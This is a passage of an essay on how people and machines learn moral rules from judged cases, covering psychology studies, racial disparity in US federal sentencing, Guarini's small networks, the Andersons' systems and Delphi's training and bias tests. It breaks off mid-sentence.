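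Nichols and colleagues explain this with the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. When one hypothesis allows only some of the outcomes that another allows, and both fit the evidence, the smaller one is more probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a game. A friend has several dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, unseen, and rolls it twelve times, getting a number lower than six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die lands below six five times in six, and a ten-sided die only half the time. Each roll therefore favours the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by a factor of about 1.67, and twelve rolls favour it by that factor to the twelfth power, or about 460.

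The two litter rules overlap in the same way. Someone who drops a packet and leaves it there breaks both, while someone who walks past it breaks only the wider one. If the wider rule were in force, teachers would sometimes tell off people who walked past, so each telling-off for dropping litter makes the wider rule a little less likely.

A single case should favour the narrower rule only modestly, though. If people who walked past made up half of those who broke the wider rule, one boy who dropped a packet would favour the narrower rule by two to one. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that one example of someone causing the outcome on purpose was enough for people to infer the narrower rule. They suggest that learners have an *overhypothesis*, an expectation about what rules are generally like. Most rules people have encountered forbid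 doing things, so they expect a new rule to do the same.

Ayars and Nichols tested this by varying the rules people learned first. Some participants learned three rules against allowing an outcome, and others learned three rules against producing one. The first group was more likely to think that the next rule also forbade allowing something. Three such rules had more effect than one. In the final study, people who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

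An overhypothesis about race could form in the same way, although these studies were not about race. If a deputy head noticed that teachers enforced the rules on hair, noise and lateness mainly against Black students, he might expect race to matter in cheating cases before reading any.

People also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), learners who saw only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and learners who saw only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who saw one of each still leaned towards thinking that unmentioned acts were allowed, though less so if the act might do harm. Similarly, if a sheet of principles lists only what the deputy head must ignore, he may feel free to use everything else in the file, including a student's street, which can stand in for race.

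### Four verdicts about one group

The size principle has an uncomfortable consequence when every example comes from the same group. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island of about a hundred cartoon creatures. In most versions, the creatures belonged to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four creatures with ribbons, all from one group, as "against the rule". Participants judged whether other creatures with ribbons were also breaking the rule.

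Suppose the four came from a group that made up a fifth of the island. If the rule covered everyone, the chance that four violators picked at random would all come from that group is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If it covered only that group, the chance is 1. The four cases are therefore 625 times as likely under the narrow rule. In general, the probability of seeing *n* examples if a hypothesis *h* is true is (1/size(*h*))ⁿ, so each new example multiplies the smaller hypothesis's advantage by the same factor.

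| Violators' group as a share of the island | How far four cases favour the narrow rule | Probability of the wide rule, starting from even odds | Judgements applying the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults moved in the direction the formula predicts, but they were much more willing to include the other group than it predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias would have to differ greatly between rows. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, then to end up at 28 per cent in the first row, a learner would have to start out thinking the wide rule about 240 times as likely as the narrow one. To end up at 48 per cent in the last row, they would have to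 think it only about twice as likely. People seem to have responded to the size of the group far less than the formula predicts.

The researchers repeated the 20 and 80 per cent versions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33 per cent of usable trials when that group was small, and in 18 per cent when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds seldom restricted it in either version. About 60 per cent of the time, they applied the rule to every creature they were asked about, almost as if they had been told that group membership didn't matter.

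Partington and colleagues argue from these results that people don't need a tribal instinct to learn a rule that applies only to one group. At a school where a fifth of the students are Black, a newcomer might see four students sent home for wearing hats, all of them Black. He would have good statistical grounds for suspecting that the rule applies only to Black students. He may be right, but this reasoning assumes that he has seen a random sample of the students who wore hats. If teachers watch Black students more closely, a rule for everybody can also produce four Black offenders in a row, and a newcomer who doesn't know about the extra scrutiny will learn a racist rule that the school doesn't have.

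### Rules that lose their reasons

Outside the laboratory, adults also tell children what the rules are. Nichols's book on his theory, *Rational rules*, gives statistical explanations of how people work out what a rule covers. According to May, Nichols thinks children mostly learn that a rule exists by hearing it from someone. But adults rarely state the whole rule. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children in which explicit moral teaching was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". The child has to work out for herself whom the command covers and why.

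*Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) traces what happens to a reason as people pass on advice. The first participants read that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks, and wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Each of the next participants read one of those messages instead of the original text and wrote their own, and so on for four generations of ninety people. The study repeated this with four other dangers, such as caves with tigers in them.

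Over the generations, more and more of the messages gave the instruction without the reason, and people came to see the advice as a prohibition. On a six-point scale, average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48, before anyone had passed anything on, to 4.32 by the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The original text mentioned neither a ban nor a punishment.

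If people still knew the reason for the rule, they could work out how far it extends. A Glerk who knows about the poison can work out that berry juice is dangerous too, and that a harmless variety is fine to eat. The school's rule that "owning up counts towards a lighter penalty" may once have come with a reason, perhaps that a confession spares other students from suspicion. A deputy head who knows that reason can see why owning up matters less when the student still has the phone in her hand.

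*Learning social rules* makes a similar objection to Nichols's theory. It is sensible to read an arbitrary rule narrowly, but improving a rule requires asking what it is for. The post's example is a law that lets men vote but not women. It is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies only to men, and a law that distinguished odd from even birthdays would be no more arbitrary. A learner who only works out whom the existing law covers never asks what voting rights are for.

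May points out that the learners in Nichols's account get their evidence mostly from what parents or society treat as a violation, which need not be a good guide to ethics. He doubts that such learning explains how Americans' attitudes to gay people changed in a few decades. Attitudes shifted across age groups and religious denominations, so generational replacement explains little of the change. May thinks a larger cause was that people discovered that a daughter or friend they already loved was gay and, without being given new verdicts, found they could not reconcile their respect for her with their general view of gay people.

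### Giving up a rule, or picking up a silly one

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, produced a conflict of this kind in one sitting. They asked 195 people to judge a series of short stories. About half the participants ended by judging whether it would be right to take one person's organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everyone rejects. The others read a story with no moral problem instead. All the participants then rated their agreement with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should always do whatever it takes to save as many people as possible.

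People who had just judged the transplant case agreed less with the principle. Of the original 195 participants, 67 came back about six hours later and rated the principle again. Among these 67, the difference between the two groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. Their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the participants who dropped out.

The researchers gave these people no verdict, reason or new rule. Their own reaction to the transplant case made them agree less with the principle. A single case could have this effect because the principle was absolute. One exception refutes the claim that saving more lives is always right, but it doesn't refute the contributory principle that saving more lives counts in favour of an act. The ratings did not measure what people believed instead.

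In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave participants only outcomes to learn from. Across four experiments, 2,328 people faced thirteen realistic dilemmas between keeping to a moral rule and breaking it for what looked like the greater good. After each choice, they read what happened. Without telling them, the researchers had assigned some people to a group where breaking the rule always turned out well and others to a group where keeping it always did. In the first experiment, the share of people who chose the greater good rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the first group and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the second.

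Participants applied what they had learned to other decisions, but the effect on donations was weak. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between a charity that promotes infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. People from the condition that rewarded breaking rules gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. In the third experiment, with 834 people, Maier and colleagues could not detect an effect on donations across all participants, but they found one among those whose choices suggested that they had learned about ways of deciding, not just about whether to act. In the fourth experiment, the effect persisted in such people about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study.

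Maier and colleagues call this learning adaptive because people moved towards whatever had worked. But people learned opposite lessons from the same dilemmas, depending on which outcomes the researchers chose to show them. Similarly, a deputy head will find out if a student he let off cheats again, but never whether a student he suspended would have behaved just as well after a warning.

People can even learn to decide who lives by an arbitrary factor. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), 130 adults made thirty choices about which of two equal-sized groups of hostages to save. The hostages appeared as silhouettes inside the spots of a die. The correct answer was always the group spread over fewer spots for some participants, and over more spots for others. Participants learned the pattern from being told "correct" or "incorrect", and kept applying it after the feedback stopped.

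In a second experiment, with 240 people, one group became larger than the other after the training. Participants whose rule now favoured the smaller group moved sharply away from that rule and towards saving more lives. The number of spots is morally irrelevant. People used it when nothing else distinguished the groups, but largely gave it up when the groups differed in something they cared about.

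### A name that changes the verdict

In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro, David Tannenbaum and Peter Ditto tested whether race influences how people use moral principles. College students and members of the public read a scenario in which someone could kill one man to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Participants used their own principles, and nobody told them which factors to ignore.

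Liberals were more willing to approve of sacrificing Chip than Tyrone, but more conservative participants did not show this difference. In a study about war, conservatives were more accepting of unintended civilian deaths when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, and liberals showed no significant difference.

The researchers also had people judge both versions of the first story, one after the other. Liberals' first verdict again depended on which man they read about first, but their second verdict then matched it. Someone who had approved of killing Chip apparently felt they had to approve of killing Tyrone too. This suggests that they thought they were applying a general principle. Their consistency carried the influence of race from the first verdict into the second instead of removing it.

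The two stories differ in more than the race of the man who dies. The race of the people saved also changes, and "Ellsworth III" suggests money as well as whiteness. But a later study found a similar bias. In *An Unintentional, Robust, and Replicable Pro-Black Bias in Social Judgment* (2016), Jordan Axt, Charles Ebersole and Brian Nosek asked people to choose members for an imaginary academic honour society, and found that they held Black applicants to a lower standard than white ones. These results show that race can shift the verdicts of people who would say it shouldn't, and that the direction depends on who is judging and what they are judging. They don't show that judges or teachers favour Black people.

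### Deciding what counts before opening the file

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied how respectable criteria can hide discrimination. In one of their experiments, participants assessed a man or a woman, either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever qualities the man had, but they did not see the man and the woman as having different strengths. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman.

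This is a form of special pleading, though the judge may sincerely believe he is following the merits. In the third experiment, some participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. The discrimination disappeared among these participants. They could no longer adjust how much weight they gave each criterion, so nobody needed to tell them that sex was irrelevant.

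One small experiment with imaginary applicants can't show how well this would work in a real office, where files contain facts that the people who wrote the criteria didn't foresee. But it does suggest that the deputy head could use his sheet to write down, before he opens the girl's file, how much a two-year-old offence should add to a penalty and how much an immediate confession should take off.

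In *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019), Axt, Casola and Nosek tested whether asking people to ignore a factor reduces its influence. In seven studies with more than 7,000 participants, people chose members for an honour society. The applicants differed in their grades, but also in how attractive they were and whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking people not to favour applicants on one of these two irrelevant factors slightly reduced bias on that factor but had almost no effect on the other. General warnings about bias did not reliably help. A school that wants its staff to ignore race would therefore do better to mention race than to ask them to be fair, though the effect would probably be small.

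### A written exclusion in the federal courts

American federal judges have worked for decades under a written rule that an offender's race is not relevant to the sentence. Until the 1980s a judge could usually choose any punishment up to the legal maximum, and two judges might treat the same crime very differently. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, and required it to make them "entirely neutral" as to offenders' race, sex, national origin, creed and socio-economic status. The guidelines took effect in 1987. Section 5H1.10 of the manual that judges used throughout the period described here listed those characteristics and religion as factors that "are not relevant in the determination of a sentence". A large revision that took effect in November 2025 removed the manual's "departures", which were its provisions for going outside the recommended range.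 Congress's neutrality requirement is in a statute, which the Commission cannot amend.

The manual also sets how much the relevant factors count. A judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and places the offender in one of six categories based on past convictions. A table then gives a sentencing range in months for that combination. At level 20, for example, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone with the worst record. The guidelines were mandatory at first, and a judge had to justify any sentence outside the range.

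Some numbers in the table were unfair even though the rules excluded race. Under a 1986 law, five grams of crack cocaine brought the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the Commission built that 100-to-1 ratio into its guidelines. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black, so a judge who followed the rules without considering race would still have given many Black defendants much longer sentences than white defendants who had sold the same weight of powder. Congress reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1 in 2010.

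In January 2005 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing enough crack for a maximum guideline sentence of just under 22 years. The judge then found that he had dealt in much more, and gave him 30 years. The Court held that mandatory guidelines that raised sentences in this way violated the right to a jury trial. To remedy this, it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they may choose a different sentence if it is reasonable.

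*Booker* left the line about race exactly as it was and loosened everything around it. The Sentencing Commission has repeatedly compared the sentences of Black and white men since then, using statistical methods to adjust for differences such as the offence, the guideline range and the criminal record. Its reports of 2017 and 2023 give these figures:

| Period | How much longer Black men's sentences were |
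|---|---|
| May 2003 to June 2004, guidelines mandatory | 5.5% |
| January 2005 to December 2007, after *Booker* | 15.2% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 19.5% |
| October 2011 to September 2016 | 19.1% |
| October 2016 to September 2021 | 13.4% |

The first row covers an unusual year, when Congress had just made it harder for judges to go below the guidelines, so the table doesn't establish that *Booker* tripled the gap. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that the gaps in sentence length after *Booker* were comparable to those before 2003. The Commission also refined its method for the last row. In the period that row covers, much of the gap came from the choice between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely than white men to get probation, while among men who went to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7 per cent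 longer.

Economists disagree about whether *Booker* increased racial disparity in sentencing. Crystal Yang, in *Free at Last?* (2015), found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences by almost two months, or 4 per cent of the average sentence. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi looked for a sudden change around the date of the decision and found no evidence that it had increased disparity. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach concluded in 2012 that judges' discretion may have reduced disparity, and blamed the later increase mainly on mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress sets and *Booker* did not change.

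The effect of *Booker* is hard to measure partly because the decision applied to every federal court at once, leaving no unaffected courts for comparison. Records also omit things that judges see, such as how a defendant behaved in court, and these may differ between groups for innocent or bad reasons. Studies that adjust for the guideline range also treat that range as fair. Rehavi and Starr's *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014) avoided this assumption by following cases from arrest. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes, and most of that gap could be traced to prosecutors' initial choice of charges. The odds that a prosecutor would bring a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants. A rule for judges can't prevent this because prosecutors choose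 the charges before the judge applies the rule, just as the deputy head's sheet doesn't affect which students teachers report.

David Mustard studied 77,236 federal offenders sentenced while the guidelines were mandatory, and reported in 2001 that departures from the guidelines accounted for about 55 per cent of the difference between Black and white offenders' sentences. The declaration that race was irrelevant applied to departures too, but judges had no table to follow when making them, so the guidelines constrained them least there.

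Yang also compared judges within the same courthouses, where cases are assigned more or less at random. Racial gaps were larger among judges appointed after *Booker* than among those who had served under mandatory guidelines. She suggests that the earlier judges had grown used to the guidelines and kept following them when they no longer had to. If so, years of sentencing within ranges set in advance by the crime and the criminal record taught them something that the newer judges did not learn from reading the same manual, including its statement about race.

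## Computer models trained on judged cases

Nobody can tell how much a newly appointed judge learned from cases alone, because she has heard explanations of right and wrong since childhood. But a researcher who trains a small neural network from scratch knows every example in its training data. Between 2006 and 2013 the philosopher Marcello Guarini, whose Jack and Jill cases came up earlier, used such networks to test Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that they might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles.

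### Jack, Jill and the violinist

In each of Guarini's cases, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include motives and consequences, drawn from six possible motives and eight possible consequences. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), it is impermissible for Jill to kill Jack to make money, or for Jack to let Jill die out of revenge. It is permissible for Jill to kill Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent if that saves many innocent lives. The network receives each case with a verdict (1 for permissible, −1 for impermissible) but no reason for it.

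The network has 57 neurons and reads a case one phrase at a time. Eight input neurons receive a numerical code for the phrase. Twenty-four neurons in the middle, called hidden units, combine this code with their own values from the previous phrase, which another 24 neurons have stored. By the last phrase, the hidden units represent the whole case, and a single output neuron turns their values into a verdict.

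Guarini tried giving the network a verdict only at the end of each case, and also after each phrase. With the second method, the network might be given a verdict on a killing in self-defence, and then a verdict on the same killing when many innocent people also suffer. The second method worked much better, and some networks could learn only this way. It works rather like training on contrast pairs, because the shorter and longer cases differ by a single phrase.

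In a companion paper, Guarini describes training the network on 59 cases and testing it on another 267. The most revealing cases come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up in hospital attached to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and that a woman pregnant after a rape is in a similar position. Some people agree about the violinist but oppose abortion after rape, because disconnecting yourself lets the violinist die while an abortion kills the fetus.

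Guarini trained the network on the verdicts of someone who thinks this way, without taking a side himself. In four training cases, killing someone freed the killer from an imposed burden, and the verdict was "impermissible". In another four, letting someone die had the same result, and the verdict was "permissible". The test set contained 33 new cases of each kind, and the network gave the matching verdict on all 66. Eight examples were enough partly because the network had learned from the other 51 training cases how the remaining phrases affected the verdict.

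### Looking inside the network

Guarini tested whether the network had learned something like contributory principles. He entered "Jill kills Jack" alone, which was shorter than any training case, and the output was "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with a code absent from the training cases and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, and the output was "permissible". Killing seemed to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, with killing outweighing freedom when both were present.

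A holist could reply that killing to escape a burden counts against an act as an indivisible whole, however killing and escaping a burden count in other cases. To answer this, Guarini examined the hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and a standard statistical technique finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. All the permissible cases lay on one side along that direction, and all the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

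One case lay in an odd place. Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and thereby avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as its training required, but the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured closeness by *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how spread out a group is:

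*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *x* is the case, *μ* is the centre of the group and *S* describes how the group's members vary. In one dimension, the formula divides the distance from the centre by the group's standard deviation. A case might be 4 units from the centre of a loose group with a standard deviation of 4, and 3 units from the centre of a tight group with a standard deviation of 1. Its distance is then 1 from the loose group and 3 from the tight group, so it counts as closer to the loose group.

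According to Guarini, freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but killing has more weight in the connections to the output neuron. Each factor counts in the same direction at both stages, and only its weight changes. He points out that if the network treated each case as an indivisible whole, nothing would explain why it places this killing near the permissible cases. The number of examples can't explain the placement either, since the training set had as many permissible cases of escaping a burden as impermissible ones.

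He thinks people's sense of similarity works the same way. Suppose a man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. The others might have to kill him, seriously wound him, or just ask him to make an effort. Even someone who thinks all three acts are permissible will find killing him more like wounding him than like asking him to make an effort. This would be hard to explain if the need to save lives had removed the reason against killing, as Dancy's account allows.

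I find Guarini's argument convincing about this network, but it is weaker evidence about morality. He chose the phrases and supplied the verdicts, and W. D. Ross could have accepted those verdicts, since killing never counts in an act's favour. A network would need a different internal structure if it learned from cases where being a joke counts for a remark in one setting and against it in another. Guarini accepts that his conclusions may not hold for more complex networks. He also imagines a middle position, in which factors have strong general tendencies but nobody could state all the exceptions.

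The network can't discover a factor that its inputs leave out. Guarini gives the example of rape and slavery, which share no phrase in the descriptions "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey". Someone who learns the idea of autonomy may suddenly see what the two acts have in common. The network would need a new input for autonomy and more training to make that connection. It also could not learn racism, because no phrase mentions race, but it could have learned something like sexism. If Jill had always had the better excuses in the 59 training cases, the network might have learned to excuse Jill.

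### Systems that start with a list of duties

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson give their systems more help. On their website, Machine Ethics, they describe starting from cases on which people agree, working out which features and duties matter in them, and deriving a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) classes this as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches. An early system, W.D., which the Andersons named after Ross, relied on the user to enter how far each possible action satisfied or violated each of Ross's duties.

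Their later program MedEthEx gives advice on medical ethics. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the program takes its duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics and uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a logical rule that fits the examples. In one of its dilemmas, a patient refuses treatment, and the doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good.

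*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains how GenEth, the Andersons' more general system, compares two options. It gives each option a score for each relevant feature and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers on a scale from −2 to 2, that a frightened patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic:

| | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
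|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accept the refusal | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | −2 | 4 | 4 |

The three differences place the case at a point in three-dimensional space. If ethicists judge that the doctor should try again, that point belongs in the "try again" region. If the patient instead refuses on settled religious grounds, accepting the refusal might score 2 for autonomy, which changes the autonomy difference to −3. Ethicists might then judge that the doctor should accept the refusal. The program looks for inequalities that put each judged case in the right region, such as "the autonomy difference is at least −2".

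The Andersons reported that MedEthEx learned a principle from only four of the 18 possible kinds of refusal, and that this principle also gave the right answer, by ethicists' standards, for the other 14. The principle was that a doctor should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. This is short, but as Guarini remarked in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, it covers a very limited domain.

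The program could learn so much from four cases because the ethicists had already decided what mattered, so it had to learn only how to balance three duties. This approach also allows GenEth to explain its choices by stating how the options compared on each duty and citing the principle.

Race is not one of the duties, so the principle cannot refer to it, but race can still affect the scores people enter. A doctor who takes Black patients' refusals less seriously might score those refusals as less autonomous, and the principle would then require him to press those patients harder. The written exclusion in the American federal courts had a similar weakness, because it did not bind the prosecutors who chose the charges.

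### Delphi's moral textbook

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is a much larger test of learning from judgements. In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they taught it. They also put a demonstration online, which received more than four million queries. They published a shorter account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

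They trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements by people who do small paid tasks online, known as crowdworkers. Most were educated, white and American. The judgements came from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Judgements | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations and people's "rules of thumb" about them |
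| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories in which someone acts morally or immorally |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, with labels for offensive or prejudiced implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with clear verdicts |

Delphi was built from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. Three of the Delphi researchers had earlier helped train a version of T5-11B, called UNICORN, to answer questions that require common sense. Judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what electricity does. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days.

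On new items from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models, and without any examples GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when the researchers put some examples in its instructions, so its lower score may have been partly because the instructions alone didn't make clear what kind of answer they wanted. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest only.

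Delphi also coped well with added context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It still rejected exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding such details to simpler ones. Whenever a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's changed in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5 per cent of cases.

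Those results suggest that a network can learn how reasons interact without anyone writing down a formula. But it can also make mistakes that someone applying a principle would avoid. Cade Metz's *New York Times* article *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (2021) describes a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil. Delphi answered yes when he asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, but no when he asked about saving 101. Whether or not such a killing is justified, saving one more life can't be a reason against it.

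### Whether Delphi learned from cases alone

Delphi needed surprisingly few judgements. It reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with about 1,700 training examples, 0.1 per cent of the total, and 93.2 per cent with all of them. T5 may already have learned much of everyday morality from ordinary text, in which people constantly praise, blame and explain. The 1,700 judgements would then have taught Delphi mainly how to apply what T5 had learned. A less likely explanation is that everyday morality has a simple pattern.

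The million or so Norm Bank judgements that Delphi was trained on helped it with other tasks too. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, UNICORN and T5 on 100 examples each from tests of justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and Delphi did better than the other two. The variety of the examples also mattered. Training on a mixture of simple items, such as "speaking", and more detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7 per cent accuracy. Simple items alone gave 87.1 per cent, although there were seven times as many of them.

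About 478,000 items in the Norm Bank are general statements for Delphi to accept or reject, rather than cases like those in the school's binder. The researchers took a rule of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi should accept, and generated an opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which it should reject. Another statement, that it is rude to judge people by their appearance, is close to a principle of relevance.

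Even the items that pair a situation with a verdict tend to describe kinds of act. "Ignoring a phone call" leaves out who called and why, and the verdict that it is rude will have exceptions, such as when the call comes during a meeting, so the item works much like a contributory principle. The verdict also gives part of a reason. Delphi learned to call driving without a licence "irresponsible" and throwing a metal ball "dangerous", and each word indicates what is wrong with the act. A million such entries would be something between a record of bare verdicts and a very long list of principles.

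Neither Guarini's network nor Delphi is a clean example of a machine learning morality from verdicts alone. Guarini's network had no training on text before its cases, but Guarini chose the list of phrases used to describe them. Delphi had no fixed list of factors, but it had already been trained on text that included a great deal of moral discussion.

### Who has human rights

Jiang and colleagues expected Delphi to pick up prejudices from the people who judged its examples. To measure this, they turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 38 templates, such as "… have the right to own property", and filled the gap with 213 kinds of people, including women and North Koreans. They assumed that everyone has every right, so they treated any disagreement by Delphi as evidence of bias. Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 statements.

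| Kind of identity | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.63% |
| Gender | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 0% |

Most of the errors about social class concerned poor, homeless and lower-class people, but Delphi's answers also denied some rights to rich people. The errors about race concerned Black people, African Americans, Native Americans and Indigenous people.

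Some of the wrong answers may not have reflected prejudice. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about what ought to be true or about how the world works, and in many places poor people can't exercise their rights in practice. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The remaining errors, including some about homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to attribute to this ambiguity.

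The low figure for race does not rule out racial bias in how Delphi judges cases. The test measures agreement with general statements of rights, and a model could pass it while still judging the same conduct more harshly when a Black person was responsible. Similarly, a teacher who suspends Black students for things that get white students a warning would probably agree that Black people have the right to equal treatment. Later audits of language models change the race of a person in a case and compare the verdicts.

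### Rawls and the two ends of ethics

Jiang and colleagues defend their method by appealing to a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding the principles behind people's moral judgements. A philosopher would collect judgements about many cases from people who were well informed, reasonable and sympathetic, and had nothing to gain from the outcome. The philosopher would then look for a pattern and state it as a set of general principles, which Rawls called an *explication*. Nobody could do this on a large scale in 1951, but Jiang and colleagues think crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it possible.

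Delphi predicts people's judgements but leaves out the last step of Rawls's method, because its 11 billion weights are not an explication that a deputy head could read and apply. Rawls's conditions for a good judge are also much stricter than the requirements for paid online work.

Even a careful version of the procedure would preserve a shared prejudice, because the prejudice would be part of the pattern. Jiang and colleagues report that Rawls amended his method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he held that ethics has to "work from both ends". He used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the resulting state, in which a person's judgements about cases fit her general principles. To reach it, she compares the two and may revise either when they conflict. A teacher who believes in equal treatment might realise that she would suspend a Black student for something she would excuse in a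 white one, and give up that judgement. If her principles required her to suspend a six-year-old for copying a drawing, she could change the principles instead.

Rawls gave the injustice of racial discrimination as an example of a judgement people are confident in, so any acceptable theory has to fit it. This judgement already covers a whole class of cases, much like the line about race on the deputy head's sheet. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium may therefore begin with a principle of relevance and use it to reject verdicts, even ones most people accept.

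### Adding examples about race

Jiang and colleagues made two attempts to bring in principles from above. For the first, they selected 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi, including about 16,000 related to race and 13,000 related to gender. At least three crowdworkers checked each of Delphi's answers and corrected the ones they thought wrong. The researchers then trained an improved model, Delphi+, on these corrections and the Norm Bank.

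Delphi+ misjudged 0.7 per cent of the original human rights statements, compared with 1.3 per cent for Delphi. On the "should" versions, the error rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

The new material consisted of judged examples, so in one sense Delphi+ still learned from cases. But the researchers looked for questions about race and gender because they already believed that Delphi was treating people unfairly. They had also included Social Bias Frames in the original Norm Bank to counter prejudice. So a principle about which factors should not matter guided the choice of cases, although the model received only the resulting judgements. Crowdworkers still supplied the corrections, so a prejudice that most of them shared could have gone uncorrected.

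### Adding Gert's moral rules

The second attempt, a system called Delphi-Hybrid, used rules directly. Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with ten rules in which the philosopher Bernard Gert had tried to sum up the morality that thoughtful people already use in daily life. These include rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving.

Given an act such as shooting a bear to save your child, the system first generates paraphrases and splits the act into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another language model, COMET, infers what people probably intended and what would happen next, and the system searches those inferences for signs that one of Gert's rules applies. Each application of a rule produces a further verdict. The system then links any verdicts that conflict and decides which to keep by maximising

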